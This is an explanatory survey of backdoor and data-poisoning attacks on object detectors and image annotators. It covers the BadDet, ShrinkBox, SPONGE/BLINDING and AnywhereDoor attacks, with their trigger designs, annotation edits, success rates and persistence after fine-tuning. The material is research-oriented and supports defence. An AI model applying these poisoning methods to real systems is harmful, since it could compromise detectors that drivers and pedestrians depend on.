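# Backdoor attacks on object detectors and image annotation models, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

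## What is a backdoor, and how do classifiers, annotators and detectors differ in what they output?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker, and then it makes the error the attacker wants. In image models, the trigger can be a small printed pattern, an everyday object, or a combination of objects in the same scene.

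Attackers insert most backdoors through the training data. An image model learns from many thousands of labelled photographs, and an attacker who alters a few of the photographs or labels can teach it a second association besides the intended one. The poisoning rate is the share of training images whose pixels or labels the attacker has altered, though in some papers it is the share of objects altered.

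Research on backdoors goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Most of the work since then has dealt with classifiers, which here means models that assign exactly one label to an image. Annotators decide separately for each category whether it is present in the image, and detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it. Both have received far less attention. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents an attack on detectors, says they have been studied less because their task is harder, since they have to locate objects as well as classify them.

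### Backdoors, adversarial examples and plain sabotage

Gu and colleagues imagine a user who orders a trained model and checks its accuracy on a private set of test images before accepting it. The attacker wants the model to pass that check but, on any input with the trigger, to give a different output than an honestly trained model would. The user's test images contain no triggers, so good accuracy on them is no evidence that the model is clean.

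Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. They added copies of training digits with the pixel lit and the label changed, and did this for all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On digits with the lit pixel, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still worked when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set.

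An adversarial example also makes a model fail on an altered image, but the attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness already present in a normally trained model. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and training makes the model sensitive to it. Gu and colleagues compare their work with an earlier attack that computed stickers to fool a stop-sign recogniser with no backdoor. A backdoor can use any sticker the attacker chooses, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples can be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

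Not all data poisoning creates a backdoor. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's performance on all test data, from targeted poisoning, which makes it fail on particular test images chosen in advance. A backdoor makes the model fail on any image that carries the trigger. Untargeted poisoning tends to be easy to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they note that testing on a validation set would expose such a model before anyone used it. Some backdoors need no poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that edit the weights of a finished model, in one case by flipping a single bit.

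### Who is in a position to plant one

Papers on backdoors assume very different attackers, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could tamper with. Nearly all of the work on annotators and detectors assumes one of four kinds of access.

The weakest attacker supplies only labels. Annotating images is laborious, so model owners often hire outside firms to do it, and a dishonest firm can enter false annotations. In Chen and colleagues' work, the attacker cannot edit or add images and knows nothing about the model's architecture or training procedure. The trigger must therefore be something already in the images, such as a person, a car and a traffic light appearing together. This is a label-only attack, which the papers call "clean-image". Chen and colleagues argue that the false labels would pass for ordinary mistakes, and cite a finding that 30%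 of a Google emotions dataset is badly mislabelled. That dataset consists of Reddit comments, so it is at best weak evidence about image labels.

An attacker who supplies both images and labels can do more. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the main backdoor attacks on detectors, assumes an attacker who stamps a trigger onto a small portion of a dataset's images, changes their annotations to match, and releases the dataset online. This attacker has no access to training either. The same attacker could instead alter only the images and leave every annotation correct. In this clean-annotation attack, auditing the labels alone would reveal no errors.

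An attacker who trains the model has the most freedom. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user fixes the architecture and sends it to a contractor, who returns trained weights. The contractor may poison data, change the learning rate or batch size, or set weights by hand. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker in this position in *BadDet+*, who adds a term to the training objective that penalises the detector for recognising an object that carries the trigger. They justify the assumption by noting that companies do outsource training to third parties, and that poisoned data alone was unreliable against detectors in their tests. The second reason explains why a researcher would want a stronger attacker, but it isn't evidence that such attackers are common.

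A publisher of pretrained weights has the same freedom until release, but no control afterwards. Users often retrain part of a downloaded model on their own clean data, so the backdoor has to keep working after that retraining. Distributing backdoored weights looked easy in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, and found 22 linked entries with no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user verify a file. One well-liked model did not match its listed checksum. They suspected an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

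### One photograph, three kinds of answer

The table shows what a correctly working model of each kind might return for a photograph of a street with one person, one car and one traffic light. The scores are invented.

| Model | Output for the street photograph | How it expresses that something is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "car" (probabilities: car 0.62, person 0.25, traffic light 0.11, all others 0.02) | Only through a low probability next to a higher one |
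| Annotator | person: yes; car: yes; traffic light: yes; every other category: no | A "no" for that category |
| Detector | person, box 1, score 0.97; car, box 2, score 0.94; traffic light, box 3, score 0.81 | No box |

The classifier computes a raw score for each class and passes the scores through a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The results add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest value. The annotator returns a vector of K yes/no decisions, one for each category. MS-COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes, has 80 categories, so the correct vector for this photograph has three ones and 77 zeros. The detector returns a list whose length depends on the scene. Each entry has a class, the coordinates of a rectangle and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

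These output formats limit what an attacker can change. Softmax divides a fixed total among the classes, so an attacker can only stop a classifier from outputting "car" by making it output another class. An annotator has a separate entry for each category, so an attacker can flip "car" to "no" or "truck" to "yes" and leave the others unchanged. With 80 categories, a classifier has 80 possible outputs and an annotator has 2<sup>80</sup>. An annotator's output doesn't include the number or location of objects, so a street with one car and a street with ten give the same vector, and hiding one of the ten cars doesn't change the correct output. A detector lists every car separately, so an attacker can make it report an object that isn't there, mislabel one object or all of them, or miss one.

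### How a detector arrives at its boxes

A detector has to find the objects in an image without being given their number. Images in MS-COCO contain seven objects on average and as many as 63, according to *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). Detectors usually handle this by scoring many candidate boxes and discarding nearly all of them.

Deciding which boxes to keep requires a measure of how closely two boxes match. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If two squares are each 100 pixels wide and one sits 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so their IoU is one third. Under a common rule, a predicted box counts as correctly placed when its IoU with the real object's box is at least 0.5.

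Two filters then remove some of the candidate boxes. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score falls below a set value, often 0.5 when people display results. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. An attacker can therefore make an object vanish by pushing the scores of its boxes below the threshold, without erasing all trace of it inside the network.

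Detector families differ mainly in where the candidates come from. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that works in two stages. First, a region proposal network passes over the image and evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. The network scores each one as object or background, without yet identifying the object. During training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a real box exceeds 0.7 or if it is the best match available, and as background if its IoU with every real box is below 0.3. NMS leaves about 2,000 proposals. The second stage takes the top-scoring ones, up to 300 in the paper's main tests, and labels each with a class or as background. Faster R-CNN can therefore miss an object either because the proposal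 network fails to propose it or because the second stage labels it as background.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the paper that introduced YOLO, divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. Each cell predicts several boxes, a confidence score for each box, and one set of class probabilities. The confidence should be zero if the cell contains no object. FCOS (2019) also drops the anchors and predicts a box at every location. It still produces duplicates and relies on NMS to remove them, as *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) points out.

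Transformer detectors instead learn during training not to output duplicates. DETR, presented by Carion and colleagues, has a fixed number of slots, 100 on MS-COCO according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), and each slot outputs either one object or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the assignment with the lowest total mismatch in class and position. Every unpaired slot is trained to output "no object", so a second box on the same car counts as an error. The transformer's attention layers pass information between slots, which lets the model avoid these duplicates without NMS. DINO, which appears in recent backdoor studies, is a later refinement of DETR.

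All these designs need a way to mark a candidate as empty, and Dunnett and colleagues describe two. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and DETR, have an explicit background class. Others treat a box as background when its scores for all classes are low. Dunnett and colleagues also distinguish detectors that score each class independently, such as FCOS, YOLO and DINO, from Faster R-CNN, whose softmax lowers the other classes' scores when one rises. FCOS therefore labels a box much as an annotator labels an image, while Faster R-CNN labels it more as a classifier would. Because "empty" is by far the most common correct label during training, Carion and colleagues cut its weight in the loss by a factor of ten to keep it from outweighing the real objects.

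### How annotators use the rest of the scene

The earliest annotators treated K categories as K unrelated yes/no questions. Chen and colleagues explain that they performed poorly because categories are correlated. For example, an image that contains a traffic light is more likely to contain a car. Two later designs recur in the backdoor literature. ML-GCN is graph-based. It represents the categories as points in a network, with links that reflect which ones tend to appear together, and uses those links to decide on each label. ML-Decoder is attention-based. It searches the image for the regions relevant to each label before deciding. With clean training data, ML-Decoder is more accurate on MS-COCO, scoring 90.0 against ML-GCN's 82.6 on the measure defined next.

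### The two standard scores

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well an annotator or detector performs. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects or labels that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. A class's average precision is the area under the curve of its precision plotted against its recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions of all classes. A detector's answer is right only if the class is correct and the box reaches the required IoU.

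Attack success rate (ASR) measures how well the backdoor works. For a classifier, it is the probability that an image with the trigger receives the attacker's label. Abbasi and colleagues extend it to detectors as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the desired misbehaviour occurs, which leaves each paper to define the misbehaviour. An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged mAP on clean images. Both numbers are less informative for detectors than they seem, because a model can report both the attacker's false object and the real one, and the attack still counts as a success.

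### The first backdoored detector

The second half of *BadNets* already used a detector. Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American roads to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. In the poisoned images, they scaled the trigger to the sign's bounding box and relabelled stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs.

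Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the detector backdoored with the bomb trigger, and a user who checked each class separately could have noticed the drop. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one photograph.

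They then retrained the final layers of the American model on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model built from weights without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger twentyfold before release, the scores fell to 68.3% and 45.1%. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, though strengthening it reduced accuracy on clean signs. But they counted any loss of accuracy as a success, and the result does not show that an attacker could still choose which wrong sign the Swedish model would report.

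Gu and colleagues scored the detector throughout as if it were a sign classifier. Their attack changed the label the detector gave a sign, and they measured how often that label was wrong. They did not try to make the detector miss a sign or report one where there was none.

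## What can an attacker make a detector do that a classifier cannot?

A backdoored classifier can only give the wrong label, while a backdoored detector can report an object that isn't there, miss one, mislabel one or mislabel every object in the image. In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues built an attack for each of these four errors, and researchers still group attacks on detectors in much the same way. *ODPure* (2026), a defence paper, lists misclassification, disappearance and generation, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) credits *BadDet* with exploring them systematically. Attacks developed since *BadDet* change the size of a box, make the detector report many false objects or miss real ones across the whole image, or let the attacker choose the error after training.

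### Editing the boxes

In each attack, Chan and colleagues blend a trigger into some of the training images and edit the ground-truth boxes, the annotators' record of each object's class and location. The trigger in the main experiments is a small chessboard pattern. The target class, which the attacker wants to insert or suppress, is "person".

The table takes the street photograph from the previous section, with its person, car and traffic light, through all four attacks.

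| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Boxes in the poisoned training image |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | person; car; traffic light |
| Generation | A random spot, such as the empty road | person; car; traffic light; a new "person" box around the trigger |
| Regional misclassification | On the car and on the traffic light | person; the car's box, now "person"; the traffic light's box, now "person" |
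| Global misclassification | The top left corner of the image | person; the car's box, now "person"; the traffic light's box, now "person" |
| Disappearance | On the person | car; traffic light |

In the generation attack, the attacker leaves the three real boxes unchanged and adds a fourth around the trigger, a chessboard pattern 9 pixels square. The new box is labelled as a person and is 30 pixels wide and 60 tall, roughly the shape of a standing figure. The detector learns to report a person wherever the pattern appears, which could make a self-driving car brake on an empty motorway.

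The two misclassification attacks edit the boxes in the same way and differ only in their triggers. In the regional attack, each object gets its own trigger in the top left corner of its box, so the detector learns to label anything with a chessboard on it as a person. An attacker could later put the trigger on the car but not on the traffic light. In the global attack, the image has a single trigger in its corner, and the detector has to learn that it changes the labels of objects that may be hundreds of pixels away.

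In a disappearance attack, the attacker stamps a trigger, such as a chessboard pattern, on a person in a training image and deletes the person's box from the annotations. Training treats a region without a box as background, so the detector learns to treat a person with the trigger as background. Other objects in the image, such as a car or a traffic light, keep their boxes, so the detector should still report them.

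Dunnett and colleagues point out that disappearance is a special case of misclassification, with "background" as the target class. Generation is the reverse, because the detector classifies a patch of background as an object. On this view, all four attacks make the detector misclassify candidate boxes, just as an ordinary backdoor makes a classifier misclassify a whole image.

### Inventing an object is easier than overriding one

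Chan and colleagues tested each attack on the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the one-stage YOLOv3. They used MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 categories. Their ASR has a different meaning for each attack:

- For generation, it is the share of triggers on which the detector draws a "person" box, with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5.
- For both misclassification attacks, it is the share of non-person objects that the detector now reports as persons.
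- For disappearance, it is the share of persons whose box vanishes or whose score drops below 0.5.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Trigger width (pixels) | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
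| Disappearance | 20% | 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

The 75.7% for the global attack with YOLOv3 on VOC may be an error. It matches the regional figure above it, but Chan and colleagues write that the global attack always did worse than the regional one on the same model and dataset. The detector's average precision on the inserted "person" labels was also much lower under the global attack (53.0) than under the regional one (70.5).

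The generation attack did best in every column, with the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to memorise the trigger's pattern, whatever the objects in the image look like. The trigger itself becomes the object, whereas in the other attacks it has to outweigh the features of a real car or person. The confidence scores fit this explanation. Invented persons averaged above 0.95, while relabelled objects averaged above 0.86 in the regional attack and above 0.8 in the global one.

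A patch 29 pixels wide could also hide a small person just by covering part of them. To check for this, the researchers put the same triggers on persons and ran detectors without a backdoor, and fewer than 5% of the persons vanished. The backdoored detectors had learned to give low scores to persons with a trigger. Those that vanished scored below 0.22 on average, while persons without a trigger scored above 0.75.

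Regional misclassification succeeded less often on MS-COCO than on VOC, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the many small objects in MS-COCO. Their ASR divides by all annotated objects, including those a clean detector would miss, and the attack cannot change the label of an object that the detector does not box. Part of the gap may therefore come from the detectors' ordinary weakness with small objects.

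The rows of the table aren't a controlled comparison, because the poisoning rates and trigger sizes differ. This hardly affects generation's place in the ranking, since it had the lowest poisoning rate and the smallest trigger. The order of the other attacks is less certain. With Faster R-CNN, regional misclassification was more successful than disappearance on VOC but less successful on MS-COCO.

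A backdoor is hard to detect from overall accuracy. On clean images, the backdoored detectors lost less than 10% of their performance. Even on images with triggers, mAP can stay almost unchanged. When Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every person in the MS-COCO test images, Faster R-CNN's average precision for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2, but its mAP over all 80 categories fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

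They also varied the attacks one setting at a time, using Faster R-CNN on VOC. The poisoning rate had a large effect on success, but the trigger's position had little effect as long as it also varied during training. With random positions, the regional, global and disappearance attacks reached success rates of 88.3%, 58.9% and 67.8%, all within three percentage points of the original results. An almost invisible trigger, blended in at 10% strength, worked nearly as well as one at 50% for every attack except disappearance. Disappearance was also the only attack that became less successful when they replaced "person" with a rarer target class.

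Newer detectors have proved at least as easy to attack. *DETOUR* placed a plain patch in the top left corner of the image and reached success rates on DETR of 100% for generation, 97% for disappearance and 85% for global misclassification, though the disappearance attack used a poisoning rate of 70%. The patch stayed in one place throughout training, and moving it made the attack much less effective. The average rates over positions across the whole image were 27%, 16% and 4%. Dunnett and colleagues measured about 99% for regional misclassification on three detectors, but those detectors also reported the true class for 45% to 76% of the triggered objects.

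### What survives retraining on clean images

Chan and colleagues checked whether the backdoors remain after a user fine-tunes the detector. They trained detectors on poisoned MS-COCO images, fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, and tested them on VOC images with triggers.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN before | Faster R-CNN after | YOLOv3 before | YOLOv3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
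| Disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

After fine-tuning, the generation attack worked almost as well as before and the disappearance attack was somewhat weaker, while both misclassification attacks mostly failed. Chan and colleagues explain the difference by what each backdoor depends on. Generation needs only the trigger, while disappearance also needs the features of a person. Misclassification has to work on all the other categories, and the two datasets define some categories differently. In VOC, "tv" includes monitors, computers and laptops, while MS-COCO has a separate category for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of "tv" objects as persons, compared with 38% of cars.

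The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two categories and is probably incomplete. Cars look much the same in both datasets, yet 38% is well below the 59% to 63% that the regional attack averaged over all categories before fine-tuning. The objects in VOC should also have been easier targets than the small ones in MS-COCO. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between trigger and label even where the category stayed the same.

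Chan and colleagues tested only one pair of datasets, and all 20 VOC categories have counterparts in MS-COCO. The result might differ for a user whose dataset has no "person" category. For users who keep the target category, retraining protects least against attacks that invent or hide objects.

### Shrinking a box

The attacks described so far add, delete or relabel boxes. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) keeps the label but makes the box smaller. It targets low-cost driver-assistance systems that judge distance from a single camera. A car's box gets shorter as the car gets farther away, so such a system can estimate distance from the box's height. If a trigger makes the detector draw the box too small, the system places the car too far away and may warn the driver late.

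To decide how much to shrink each training box, the researchers fit a curve to the data, d = k/h + c, where d is the car's distance, h is the height of its box, and k and c are constants. They use the height of the true box to estimate the car's distance, add 5 metres, solve for the new height, and shrink the width in proportion. With invented constants of k = 600 and c = 0, a car 20 metres away has a box 30 pixels tall. At 25 metres the box would be 24 pixels tall, so the attacker cuts its height and width by a fifth.

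Shahzad and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv9m on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, with 4% of the training objects poisoned. They report an ASR of 96%. In a separate model that estimates distance from the boxes, the average error on triggered cars rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. Their definition of ASR favours the attack, because it includes only detections that already overlap the shrunken box with an IoU of at least 0.6, and counts one as a success if its height is closer to the shrunken value than to the true one.

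They also report that mAP hardly changes, even on images with triggers, because the detector's small boxes match the equally small boxes in the poisoned annotations. If a user tested the detector with correct annotations, the result would depend on the car's distance. In the example above, the smaller box keeps 64% of the original area. If it lies inside the true box, their IoU is 0.64, which passes the usual test of 0.5. A car 10 metres away would need a box with only 44% of the original area to appear 5 metres farther off, which would fail the same test. The attack is therefore easiest to hide on distant cars, where a late warning matters less.

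### Flooding and blinding the whole scene

Most of the attacks in *BadDet* cause an error close to the trigger. The attacks in *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aim to disable the detector altogether whenever a trigger appears anywhere in view. SPONGE floods the output with false boxes, and BLINDING makes the detector treat everything as background.

Both require more access than *BadDet* does. The attacker controls the whole training process, leaves every label correct, and changes the training objective. On clean images, the detector learns to find objects as usual. On images with the trigger, a second objective rewards it for failing. The two objectives conflict, and with fixed weights one could dominate the other, so Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that weights them according to the direction in which each pushes the model.

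For SPONGE, the second objective has three parts, which correspond to the stages of a detector described in the previous section:

- The detector learns to give regions all over the image a high score for containing an object, which produces a mass of candidates.
- It learns to assign those candidates high class scores, so that they pass the confidence threshold.
- It learns to make the boxes small, so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them.

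BLINDING lowers every region's score for containing an object. It also spreads each candidate's class probabilities evenly over the classes, so no class passes the confidence threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 with a poisoning rate of 10% and one randomly placed trigger that covered 1/64 of the image. They measured mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower scores than using the 0.5 threshold alone.

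| Detector on MS-COCO | mAP on clean images | mAP on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, no backdoor | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, SPONGE | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, BLINDING | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, no backdoor | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv5, SPONGE | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv5, BLINDING | 34.1 | 8.5 |

Under the same conditions, the global misclassification attack from *BadDet* reduced the mAP of both detectors to about 14. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that their attacks are stronger, but the comparison favours their attacks in two ways. Their attacker controls training, while the attacker in *BadDet* only supplies data. They also score every attack by the overall damage to mAP, which is what SPONGE and BLINDING are designed to cause. An attacker who wants a detector to falsely detect or miss a single pedestrian has no use for a complete failure, which people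 are also more likely to notice.

SPONGE also slows the detector down, because NMS has to process all the extra boxes. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the attack raised YOLOv5's processing time per MS-COCO image from 6.3 milliseconds to 137.5. This cut its speed from 159 frames per second to 7, which is too slow for ordinary video. Zhang and colleagues report an average slowdown of seven to ten times, but results from a much slower ordinary processor dominate that average. Their measurements for YOLOv5 on graphics cards, which real-time systems are more likely to use, show a slowdown of about 20 times. A classifier returns one label whatever the input, so an attacker can't slow it down by adding outputs.

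In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning YOLOv5 on a set of clean images one tenth the size of the test set left mAP on triggered images below 13. Pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, did not restore it either. They suggest that the same neurons serve both normal detection and the backdoor. When they removed parts of the training objective one at a time, the score for containing an object mattered most, which makes sense because the attack needs candidates to fill the output.

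### Choosing the error at test time

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the error after training, whereas in every attack described so far the attacker must choose it beforehand. The same backdoored detector can miss every object in one image, miss only the people in another, and label cars as buses in a third, depending on which trigger the attacker adds.

Their attacker also controls training, and trains a second neural network, the trigger generator, alongside the detector. The generator takes a description of the desired error and produces a trigger for it. At each training step, the attacker picks errors at random, has the generator make triggers for them, and edits the annotated boxes to match the errors. Both networks then train on the altered images and boxes, so the generator learns to make triggers that work on the detector, and the detector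 learns to respond to them. After training, the attacker publishes the detector and keeps the generator.

The attack by Lu and colleagues can cause five kinds of error: the detector can miss all objects, miss all objects of one class, mislabel all objects, mislabel one class as another, or report extra objects. With K classes, they count K² − K + 4 possible errors, or 384 for VOC and 6,324 for MS-COCO. The count is slightly low. For VOC's 20 classes, it includes 361 ways to mislabel one class as another, but there are 380. Separate triggers for all these errors would be too many for a detector to learn. When Lu and colleagues extended the method from *BadNets* to use one trigger per error, it worked for a single error, but its success rate fell sharply as they added more.

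Their solution, objective disentanglement, builds every error from removals and additions. The attacker fills in two lists, each with one entry per class, marking the classes to remove in one and the classes to add in the other. To turn the person in the street photograph into a car, the attacker marks "person" for removal and "car" for addition. One half of the generator makes a removal pattern, the other half makes an addition pattern, and the trigger is the sum of the two. The detector must learn K + 1 patterns of each type and how they combine. That is 42 patterns instead of 384 for VOC, and 162 instead of 6,324 for MS-COCO.

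The second technique, trigger mosaicking, adapts the trigger to detectors that process an image one region at a time. Earlier classifier attacks that could cause many different errors spread one large pattern over the whole image, so each region would contain only a fragment of it. Lu and colleagues instead generate a patch 30 pixels square and tile it across the image, so that most regions contain at least one complete copy. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 660 copies. Each pixel changes by at most 5% of its range, and triggered images look the same as clean ones to the eye.

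| Dataset and detector | Miss all objects | Miss one class | Mislabel all objects | Mislabel one class as another | Add objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| VOC, DETR | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| COCO, DETR | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% |
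| COCO, YOLOv3 | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

The backdoor lowered these detectors' mAP on clean images by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Errors that affect all objects were generally easier to produce than errors that single out one class, which attackers could cause only about half the time on MS-COCO. Adapted versions of older attacks did much worse. For mislabelling one class as another with Faster R-CNN on VOC, AnywhereDoor had a success rate of 80.6%, compared with 9.7% for the *BadNets* method and 32.5% for Marksman, an attack that lets its user choose a classifier's wrong label at test time.

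Removing objective disentanglement lowered the attack's success for all five kinds of error. Removing mosaicking lowered success most for errors aimed at a single class, as did removing a third technique that adjusts which images go into each training batch.

The experiments do not fully support some of these figures. Lu and colleagues say their attack can mislabel one class as another in hundreds of combinations, but they selected only five classes for this (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike). These form 20 ordered pairs, and four of the five are vehicles. When the attack is meant to add objects, they count an image as a success if the detector returns more boxes than it did without the trigger, whatever the boxes contain and wherever they are. *BadDet* required the new box to be labelled as a person and to be on the trigger. Lu and colleagues' attack also poisons half of every training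 batch.

Adding objects was the easiest attack in *BadDet*, but with AnywhereDoor it was among the hardest against YOLOv3, succeeding about 50% of the time even by the looser standard. This may be because AnywhereDoor's trigger covers the entire image and so doesn't mark a place for the new object. That would fit Chan and colleagues' explanation of their own result, though the attack worked much better on Faster R-CNN and DETR.

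Fine-tuning did not remove this backdoor either. In the VOC version of Faster R-CNN, it lowered the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 95.5% for making the detector miss all objects, and from 80.6% to 69.6% for making it mislabel one class as another. Pruning cut the mislabelling rate to 9.1%, but it also reduced mAP on clean images from 53.1 to 18.3.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a trigger generator trained with one detector works with another. They froze the generator and trained the second detector to respond to its triggers. Success rates mostly held, except for errors aimed at one class, and the drops were largest in combinations that involved YOLOv3. They conclude that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the victim's model. But the attacker still has to train that model on poisoned images, so a frozen generator gives no control over a detector that someone else has trained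 on clean images.

The attacker's control is imprecise. When the attacker targets one class, the detector sometimes also gets other objects wrong, especially if the target is a common class such as "person". AnywhereDoor also can't resize or move a box, or make an error depend on the rest of the scene. Lu and colleagues give the example of hiding a person next to a car while still reporting another person in the street, and they leave such attacks to future work.

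## On which datasets, and by which measures, are the attacks judged?

Chan and colleagues found that regional misclassification succeeded on 62.8% of objects with Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO. Dunnett and colleagues later tested their own version of the attack on the same detector and dataset and measured a success rate of 99.5%. Both figures may be correct, because the two teams put different triggers on different sets of objects, and these choices also affect the success rate.

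### The image collections

Researchers test most of these attacks on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Chan and colleagues used both for detectors, and Chen and colleagues used both for image annotation models. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests its attack, which hides objects of any class, only on MS-COCO.

Studies of adversarial examples use NUS-WIDE, another benchmark for annotators, which consists of photographs from websites. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, trained annotators on 150,000 of its images, then searched for tiny changes to test images that would flip chosen labels.

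Two further datasets contain traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues add triggers digitally to images from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), then test the same detectors on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which shows real objects with physical triggers on them. PTSD comes from *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), whose examples include a give-way sign that the detector classifies as a 110 km/h limit. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses both datasets to check whether results with digital triggers hold for physical ones. Some teams build their own datasets. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses one with about 11,800 images, in which ordinary T-shirts and hats are the triggers.

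| Dataset | Content | Size and split |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Everyday scenes, 20 categories | 9,900 images, with separate training and test sets |
| VOC 2012 | The same 20 categories | 11,000 images; some researchers add them to VOC 2007 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes, 80 categories, seven objects per image on average | 122,000 images, often 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation |
| NUS-WIDE | Web photographs, 81 categories, one to five labels per image | Over 250,000 images, of which 150,000 or so serve for training |
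| MTSD | Traffic signs; researchers add the triggers digitally | About 2,500 training images in the version Dunnett and colleagues use |
| PTSD | Real objects with physical triggers | Testing only |

The sizes of VOC and MS-COCO come from Chen and colleagues, and the description of NUS-WIDE comes from *MGIC* (2024), a study of attacks that reconstruct private training images. The MS-COCO split is the one Carion and colleagues used for DETR. Chen and colleagues must have split the dataset differently, because they describe 280 images as about 0.35% of their training set, which implies about 80,000 images. The MTSD figure is inferred similarly from Dunnett and colleagues' remark that 50 images are about 2% of their training data.

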